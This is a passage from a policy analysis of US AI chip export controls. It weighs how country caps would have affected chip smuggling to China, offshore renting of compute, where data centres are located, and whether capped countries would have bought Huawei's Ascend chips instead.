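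For the later estimate, CNAS used press investigations and sellers' own claims. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, and CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It then modelled two general smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in various countries. In the other, working cloud companies act as fronts, buying large numbers from manufacturers and sending some of them on to China. CNAS produced the range by running the model many times with different plausible values for the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

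The newest estimate is higher and comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and most of the smuggled power arrived in 2025.

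Epoch AI estimated the flow of diverted chips into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted doubtful allegations, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would sell 112,500 a year. After an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, this method gave 700,000.

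The export-side figure depends mostly on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled there would be 600,000 at 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and just under 190,000 at 80%.

The estimates also depend partly on one another. Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. All three rely on many of the same news stories. Still, the supporters were right that the problem was large. Even Epoch AI's low figure of 290,000 is almost six times the basic cap that the diffusion rule would have placed on one middle-tier country's imports.

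### What prosecutors have proved

The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 that seventeen defendants had been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. The charges concern the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations that Epoch AI counted.

In the largest indictment, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent servers on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100 equivalents. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but also allege that the front company passed on most of what it bought.

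Firmer evidence supports much smaller quantities. A plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global, under 1% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Other entries range from a student with six chips to a company with about 10,000. Outside the United States, Singapore charged three people with fraud in February 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers.

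Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is the second-largest entry on the list. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 or so would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be newer models. Nobody has shown publicly where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

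The official account of the investigation runs as follows:

- 2024: the Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- May 2025: its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspect the company. The Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
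- 17 November 2026: the two departments describe that investigation as still under way.

Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's lawyer intervened before the pause. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department and adds that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November. House Democrats have asked for the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), which notes that the official statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. Megaspeed told the Associated Press (2026) that it takes complying with American export controls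 "extremely seriously".

The case gives some support to both sides. Officials noticed Megaspeed without a worldwide licence requirement, which suggests that targeted policing can find a large suspect. But Nvidia kept selling to it until the year after the investigation began. If the missing chips went to China, most may have left before anyone intervened, as supporters of the rule had warned.

### What a cap would have limited

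Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. Each of the two alleged diversions is more than twice the basic cap of 50,000 H100 equivalents, so a front company without approved status could not have bought that much under one country's cap. Megaspeed's reported imports of 136,000 chips, whether or not any were later diverted, would have filled a cap almost three times over even if each chip were no better than an H100, although BIS would not have counted chips that arrived before 2025.

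The known cases may be misleading, however, because investigators and reporters are more likely to notice a huge scheme than a small one. Reporters who visited Chinese chip markets in 2024 found dozens of dealers, many with only dozens of chips to sell. Small purchases through shell companies, the first route in CNAS's model, could have fallen under the diffusion rule's exemption for small buyers.

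A simple comparison shows how much difference a cap could make. Suppose that companies without approved status in one country want to buy 300,000 H100 equivalents over three years, and that a third of what they buy leaks to China. The first figure is roughly the size of Megaspeed's imports, if those had the same mix of models as the missing chips. The second is slightly less than the share of Megaspeed's chips that seems to be missing. The fourth row adds 20 front companies that each buy the full exempt amount of 1,700 a year.

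| Case, over three years | H100 equivalents bought | Share that leaks | H100 equivalents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country without a cap | 300,000 | One third | 100,000 |
| One country with a cap | 50,000 | One third | About 17,000 |
| One capped country where every licensed buyer is a front | 50,000 | All | 50,000 |
| The same country, with 20 more fronts using the exemption | 152,000 | All | 152,000 |
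| 100 capped countries | 5,000,000 | One tenth | 500,000 |

The cap cuts the loss through one country by more than 80%, as long as the exemption doesn't leak. With 20 well-hidden front companies, the capped country could lose more than the uncapped country does in the first row. The last row is less favorable to the rule. A hundred capped countries that each lost a tenth of their licensed chips would together lose about 167,000 H100 equivalents a year, slightly more than the 159,000 that Epoch AI gives as its median estimate for smuggling in 2024. Fourteen countries whose caps leaked completely would lose 700,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

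Smugglers could reach these totals only by working in all those countries at once. They would have to set up convincing companies in each one and compete with honest buyers for licences, which is much harder than running one big front company in Malaysia. So the caps would have made smuggling at the scale of 2025 more difficult, but they could not have guaranteed a low total.

The licence requirement alone would have provided some of the benefit, because a licensing officer could have asked why a company as new as Megaspeed needed so many chips. The cap provides further benefit only when the officer believes a false answer.

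### Renting is a separate problem

A smuggled chip goes to someone the seller could not lawfully supply. When a Chinese company rents a chip instead, the chip stays in Malaysia or Brazil, the operator can cut the customer off, and nobody has to lie about the chip's location. Before November 2026, such rentals were generally legal, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch AI left them out of its estimate.

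American officials now describe smuggling and offshore renting in similar language. When BIS announced the November rule, it said that it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". A May 2026 Anthropic paper treated smuggling, offshore renting and copying the output of American models as separate ways that Chinese laboratories had stayed near the frontier, according to Patrick (2026), in *Nvidia denies Latin America role in China chip smuggling*.

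Renting may give China as much computing power as smuggling does. ByteDance expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, twice its own draw to allow for the rest of the server and cooling, that would power roughly 450,000 H100s, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. ByteDance would install fewer than that because its apps also need ordinary servers, but this is only one company's plan, and smuggling estimates don't include the computing power China rents.

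A country cap limits renting only indirectly, by limiting how many chips a country has to rent out. Malaysia could have stayed within its cap while renting all 50,000 of those chips to Chinese customers, and approved operators outside the cap could have offered many more, although the diffusion rule separately restricted very large training runs. To limit renting directly, BIS has to make operators check their customers, as it did in November 2026, but those checks can't help once a chip has been removed from the operator's facility.

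### Do smugglers move when one route closes?

The main argument for covering every country is that smugglers will otherwise move to countries without controls. The Carnegie Endowment argued this in May 2025. Smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and Carnegie expected that U.S. controls on Southeast Asia would push it elsewhere again, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America".

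Eighteen months later, BIS named Brazil along with four Southeast Asian countries in its new licence requirement, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Brazil's inclusion is weak evidence that controls push smuggling into other countries, although it appears to match Carnegie's prediction. Carnegie predicted what would happen after controls on Southeast Asia, but BIS imposed the requirement on all five countries on the same day, so licences in Malaysia could not already have pushed smugglers to Brazil. Investigations in Singapore during 2025 might have done so, but no published evidence shows it.

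There is also little public evidence of smuggling through Brazil. Epoch AI's report, from seven months before the rule, describes no Brazilian case. Patrick reported that Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's head for Latin America, denied in June 2026 that the region was a route to China. Nvidia has an obvious interest in denying this, but BIS has not offered evidence to the contrary, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that the rule gives no reason for listing Brazil.

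According to the newsletter, the most likely explanation for Brazil's listing is the data centre that ByteDance is building at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. A week before BIS issued the rule, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reported that the company was considering a second phase. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*, writes that Washington wants to keep Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to reach chips they could not buy directly. The columnist Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also connects the rule with ByteDance's site and with computing power that Brazil hopes to sell abroad. If these accounts are right, BIS listed Brazil mainly because Chinese companies could rent computing power there, whereas Carnegie's prediction was about smuggling.

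One objection to this explanation is that BIS did not need to name Brazil to reach Pecém, because the same rule's licence requirement for rented chips applies everywhere. But that requirement exempts recommender systems, which are central to ByteDance's business. The licence requirement for the five countries has no such exemption, according to BIS's summary of the two controls. Naming Brazil therefore let BIS require licences for Pecém's chips even if they were used only to recommend TikTok videos. Whether officials intended this is unknown, but the effect was quick. By 3 December banks were reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for the project, although construction continued, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026).

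The earlier move to Southeast Asia is also hard to interpret. If CNAS's estimates are roughly right, smuggling grew from a few thousand chips at most in 2023 to about 140,000 in 2024. A trade growing that fast will spread to new countries even if nobody has driven it out of the old ones, and Southeast Asia was building data centres quickly anyway.

There is better evidence that smugglers respond to changes in what China can buy legally. The US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, and the Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July. When the US lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, at least at first. This suggests that demand can move from legal to illegal channels within months, and it may do so again now that BIS has restricted renting. But it doesn't show whether smugglers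 who can no longer operate in Malaysia could easily start again in Brazil.

Smugglers who move to a new country need new companies, brokers and plausible data centres there, and a huge order from a country with few data centres attracts attention. Aguiar described companies asking for large quantities of chips in countries where Nvidia had never done business. He said Nvidia asks what the chips are for and where the data centre is, and turns the buyer away if the answers fall short. Moving could therefore make large schemes easier to spot, though small purchases would still look ordinary almost anywhere.

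### Controls on every country without caps

The case for policing a few places depends on the US government acting quickly, and it has been slow. About two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers moved 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 alone. Delay does more harm because Chinese law does not forbid dealers to sell the chips once they are in China, so enforcement has to work before they arrive.

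CNAS proposed monitoring every country without limiting any of them. Companies would have to notify BIS each time a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or changed owner. CNAS also wanted rewards for whistleblowers, stricter checks by chipmakers and their distributors, more intelligence on smuggling, and a way for owners to prove that their chips were not in China. Under a notification rule, officials would have learned early that a young company was buying tens of thousands of chips. BIS can also block a suspicious buyer without controlling exports to its whole country. It put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public.

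But notification works only if somebody recognises a false story, and a good front company can pass quite close inspection. In 2024 a broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled. Supporters of caps could cite this as a reason to limit how many chips one mistake can let through. But a country cap would not have stopped this order either, because the order would have used less than 5% of the cap.

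The evidence supports some worldwide control on large purchases, at least enough to ensure that BIS knows about them before the chips ship. Listing a country only after smuggling appears there was too slow in Southeast Asia. The case for a cap in every middle-tier country is weaker. A cap would have constrained schemes as large as the two that dominate the known cases, but BIS could also have refused those sales through licensing, and the small-order exemption left room for many smaller schemes. A cap would have helped most against a front company that fooled licensing officers and bought on Megaspeed's scale. It would also have burdened honest buyers in more than a hundred countries, most of which have not been linked to smuggling in any published case.

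Listing only a few countries also burdens honest buyers, and Brazil's case shows that a government may list a country on little public evidence. Lucas reports that the Brazilian software association ABES warned that the licence requirement would raise costs and put local companies at a disadvantage against American ones. If BIS has evidence of smuggling through Brazil, publishing some of it would help Brazilian officials look for the chips. But finding missing chips will not resolve BIS's concern if it is really about ByteDance's use of chips at Pecém.

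## Would caps have kept frontier compute in US and allied hands?

Even without smuggling, BIS would have had a reason to limit exports, because it wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and close partner countries. The White House wrote that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology". The caps never took effect, so events since January 2025 give a rough idea of where companies build without them.

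### Four kinds of control

Chips can be in American hands in one sense and not in another. Suppose an American cloud company installs 50,000 H100s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and rents them to a Chinese firm. Four parties would then have some control:

- Malaysia could tax or inspect the data centre, cut off its electricity or seize it.
- The cloud company, as the owner, could choose its customers and end a contract.
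- The Chinese firm would decide what to train, and could keep the model after the lease ended.
- The United States could refuse to let the site have replacements or newer chips.

Even within the United States, the companies that own AI computing power are often not the ones that use it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI.

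Counting a country's positions in the AI supply chain by location can give a different result from counting them by company nationality. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, linked Swiss companies to nine positions but found only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnam had four on its territory and one through its companies. They concluded that neither location nor company nationality is enough to give a government control.

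The country cap limited how many chips unapproved companies could bring into a tier 2 country, so it affected both location and local ownership. The 7% and 25% limits affected only location, since an approved company owned its chips wherever it put them. None of these limits determined who could rent the chips, a gap that Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* when the rule came out.

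Washington could cut off supply through licences and the foreign direct product rule before the caps, and it still can. The industry's rapid growth strengthens that power. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, 60% of it is less than a year old. A buyer that Washington cut off would keep its chips, but its share of the world's computing power would fall by 60% within a year.

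Taiwan could in principle do something similar. Almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese foundry, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. China has a larger share of chips by number, about 18%, but many of them are weaker models, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

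Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which is partly why it is lower than the 10% share located in China.

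America's partners have surprisingly little compute, so "US and allied hands" has mostly meant American hands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share in 2025 at under 5%, and found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major cluster in operation, though all three were in tier 1 and could have bought as many chips as they liked.

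The largest sites show the same pattern. The American figures below come from Epoch AI's *Data centers* database as of late November 2026, and the Malaysian figure comes from a slightly earlier version. All the figures are for the power available to the computing equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Location | Owner or operator | Power (MW) |
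|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | DayOne | 473 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Abu Dhabi | G42 and partners | 200 (planned for 2026) |

China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

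### Did frontier compute move abroad?

Overall, new AI computing power did not shift away from the United States. 何 reported that the country took 78% of it in the first half of 2026, more than its average since 2022. The five largest sites that companies are planning or expanding are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The biggest is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

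The 25% limit on chips outside tier 1 would therefore have barely constrained the largest American companies as a group. Even if the five biggest had owned every AI chip outside the United States and China, only about a quarter of their chips would have been abroad (18 ÷ 71 = 25%), and many of those chips are actually in tier 1 countries or belong to somebody else. The limit would still have affected individual companies, especially Oracle, which SemiAnalysis had found to be far above it.

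The Gulf is a poor test of what the market would do by itself, because Washington kept deciding how many chips the UAE and Saudi Arabia could have. The 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE is small compared with the American sites. It was due to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). Around May 2026, the first chips had arrived and the 200 megawatts were due "soon", according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

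At full capacity, that phase would have less than a quarter of Abilene's power, but it would still hold far more chips than the caps allowed an unapproved buyer. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a server with 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, nearly eight times the UAE's basic cap. The whole campus is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, well above the Wisconsin site, though the UAE has yet to show that it can build on that scale.

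Malaysia is a better test, because until November 2026 most buyers there could import chips without a licence. At one point in 2026, Nusajaya, in Johor, was the fifth-largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI had found anywhere. The basic country cap would have allowed only about 26 megawatts of GB300s. Under that cap, DayOne could not have built a 473-megawatt site for advanced chips without winning approval as a national operator or finding a tenant that already had approval.

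The caps would probably have prevented at least one very large cluster in a tier 2 country. Whether that cluster weakens the United States depends on who uses it. If an American company rents the chips to serve customers in Asia, the United States loses little except some influence over the data center. It loses much more if a Chinese company trains models there, but moving the same chips to Japan would have helped only if the operator there refused that customer.

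### Why most of the chips stayed in America

Cost matters less to where data centres are built than supporters of the caps expected. They feared that cheap energy and government money would draw data centres abroad. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that a 100-megawatt site would cost about the same in total in the UAE as in the United States, although the UAE had no site that large at the time. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the construction budget, according to Bank of America figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour can reduce only the remaining 20% or so.

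Speed matters more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, but 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is for favorable locations such as Texas, and it depends on companies generating their own electricity, usually with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Without that option, the researchers think American projects would take about as long as German ones.

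These estimates leave out the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a site in the UAE would be worth 3.5% more than an American one in peacetime, but 7.8% less in a prolonged war. According to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, the attacks also gave the UAE more reason to spread its investment across the AI industry instead of concentrating on data centres.

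America's advantage could disappear quickly. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. In the Carnegie model, one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The caps would then have mattered much more than in 2026. American companies could have moved as much computing power as they liked to Finland and Canada, as long as half of their total stayed at home, but only limited amounts to India and the UAE. The best argument for the caps may be that they were a kind of insurance against a power shortage at home.

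Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and makers of memory and chip packaging were also struggling to keep up. Under those conditions, a cap on the UAE would have sent chips elsewhere without reducing the total number. Many would have gone to American sites if those sites had enough electricity. Otherwise, they might have gone to Norway or waited in a warehouse in Texas.

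### What the thresholds mean in current chips

The limits used by BIS and in the 2026 rules differ greatly in size and are easier to compare in GB300s. Each GB300 counts as about 60,000 TPP. SemiAnalysis's calculation implies this value, and the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives 60,000 for a chip with the same memory and power draw. The last column uses TrendForce's estimate of server power.

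| Limit | TPP (millions) | GB300s | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, November 2026 | 12 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Small-order exemption, per year | 26.9 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Lightest review, leaked draft | under 60 | under 1,000 | under 2 |
| Basic country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 13,200 | 26 |
| Country cap with assurances | 1,580 | 26,300 | 51 |
| Gulf approvals, per company | 2,100 | 35,000 | 68 |
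| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 84,400 | 164 |
| Top category, leaked draft | 12,000 | 200,000 | 389 |

The top category in the leaked draft started at about 15 times the basic country cap and a thousand times the November threshold for rented chips. That category was for projects big enough to need a deal between governments, while BIS set the November threshold, which amounts to fewer than three full server racks, for customers it did not want to have much computing power at all.

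### How a fixed cap changes over time

A fixed cap in TPP allows fewer chips each year as chips get faster. In principle the country can still do as much computing as before, but in practice it loses some. The GB300 gets its 60,000 TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one. At 8 bits it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 13,200 GB300s would do the 8-bit work of about 33,000 H100s instead of 50,000.

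The bigger change is in how much compute the country has relative to everyone else. In September 2024, the largest data centre that Epoch AI had recorded, Colossus 1, had computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s, so one country's basic cap equalled half of it. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1,475,000 H100s, and the same cap equalled about 3% of that. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year, any fixed amount's share of it will fall by about 94% in three years.

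BIS might have raised the cap after 2027, and supporters could say that the shrinking share was intended, since it would have kept tier 2 countries from catching up. But approved companies' limits were percentages, so the number of chips they allowed would have grown with the industry. An approved American company with a million H100 equivalents could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia. If its stock grew 2.5 times a year, its Malaysian allowance would have reached about 440,000 after two years, while unapproved buyers there would still have shared 50,000.

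The combination would therefore have secured American ownership of computing power in tier 2 more reliably than it kept that computing power in America. Malaysia could have hosted a large and growing cluster, as long as a company like Microsoft owned most of it. Approved local companies could also have grown, up to their own fixed limits. That outcome fits the rule's security aims quite well, since Washington can easily regulate Microsoft, but it does less to keep the industry in the United States.

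### Does cheaper training make a lead worth less?

A week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on just over 2,000 chips, about 4% of the number that a single tier 2 country could have bought. Critics concluded that limiting clusters would achieve little, because clever methods could replace large ones.

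The argument is about algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 100,000 GB300s today would take about 33,000 next year. The year after, it would take about 11,000, which is within one country's basic cap. On these assumptions, the cap delays a country by about two years for that model.

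The cap was loose even without such progress. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold at which BIS started to control model weights. BIS could have refused to license so many chips to one buyer, but the cap by itself would not have stopped the run.

How much cheaper training matters depends on which danger the caps were meant to address. If the danger is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the concern is its absolute level of ability, which cheaper training eventually puts within reach of a capped country. A delay still gives time to prepare, which is what BIS wanted from its 12-month gap for approved national operators. Relative ability matters more if the danger is losing a race. The leader can use the same methods on a much larger cluster, so cheaper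 training does not necessarily close the gap.

Evidence from 2026 gives the critics some support. Chinese laboratories have stayed near the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the world's computing power. But Anthropic attributed this partly to smuggled chips, rented chips and copying the output of American models, so their progress does not show what better algorithms alone could do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that companies other than the leading laboratories probably use most AI computing power. The national totals that BIS capped are therefore only a loose guide to whether anyone in a country can build a frontier model.

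Supporters reply that a company still needs chips to answer customers' questions after it has trained a good model, and cheaper answers may bring in more customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips to serve customers would help explain this, but so would lower prices in China.

Companies' chip purchases are better evidence of whether efficient training has made large clusters unnecessary. If it had, demand should have eased after DeepSeek's success. But almost two years later, buyers still wanted more chips than the industry could make, and the record for the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. The buyers could all be wrong, though, and many are buying partly because their competitors are.

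A lead in computing power may also become more valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the world's total stock of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on the rate of chip production. A large cluster in Abu Dhabi or Johor would then use chips that a leading American laboratory wanted, unless that laboratory was renting the cluster.

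## Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

Critics of the caps expected Huawei to win the customers that BIS turned away. Export control specialists call this backfilling: a foreign supplier takes the sales that a control stops the controlling country's firms from making. For a cap on Malaysia or Brazil to have that effect, five things must be true:

1. Huawei or another Chinese company has chips to spare.
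2. The chips are good enough for the buyer's purposes.
3. Software and technical support make them usable.
4. The buyer prefers them to its other options, such as renting from an American cloud company or applying for approved status.
5. The buyer stays with them once American chips become available again.

Because no cap ever took effect, the evidence is indirect. It consists of estimates of Chinese output, a few offers Huawei made to governments without caps, and China's own experience.

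### Does China have chips to spare?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 for 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder. The two figures for 2025 are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

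Bloomberg's sources gave lower figures, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. They said Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. It planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip, across all Ascend models. The 910C and the newer 950 each contain two dies, so 1.6 million would make about 800,000 of them, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate.

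Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 750,000 use slower memory. The remaining 510,000 or so depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

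Huawei has also been using up old dies. The Decoder reports that it had stockpiled over 2.9 million made by TSMC, despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out too, but forecast that SMIC, China's largest foundry, would have enough capacity to replace it. SMIC is slow, however. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC. SMIC also gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer.

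Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes they get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. If they use it about as well as Huawei does, their chips would add about a third to what Huawei can make with CXMT's memory.

Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. But to make up for a cap, Huawei would only have to supply what a capped country could not get elsewhere. One country's basic cap was about 50,000 H100 equivalents, or 6% of Huawei's output for the year. Huawei could have doubled the allowance of five countries with a little over a quarter of its production.

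To sell chips to capped countries, Huawei would have had to divert them from Chinese customers, who already want more than it can make. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

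So China has no commercial surplus of chips. It could still export some for political reasons, and The Straits Times describes a campaign, backed by Beijing, to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. If Beijing wanted a foothold in Egypt or Malaysia, it could make Chinese buyers wait for a few thousand chips, but a delay of several hundred thousand would seriously harm Chinese AI companies.

### Good enough to run a model, harder to train one

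Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, the processor inside GB300 systems, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to outperform Huawei's by a factor of about 17.5 in 2027.

Price narrows the gap. Huawei has published no authoritative price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI thinks $20,000 is a reasonable guess, against about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters because a chip answering a user's question has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. A Brazilian company that wanted to run an existing chatbot could therefore get fair value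 from a 950DT, at least on paper.

Training is harder, partly because of software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which they have used and improved for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. A Malaysian ministry would probably not do better than DeepSeek. The software may improve as Chinese laboratories use Ascends more and report problems, but Epoch AI says this process has only just begun.

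Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans systems of 8,192. But data has to pass through shared links between distant chips, so a large system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips. A buyer with few specialists would depend heavily on Huawei to set this up.

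Renting avoids much of the difficulty because Huawei's own staff run the machines. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers have been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950s since 30 November. Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. TechNode doesn't say how many chips are on offer, and they may well be in China.

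### What Huawei has offered abroad

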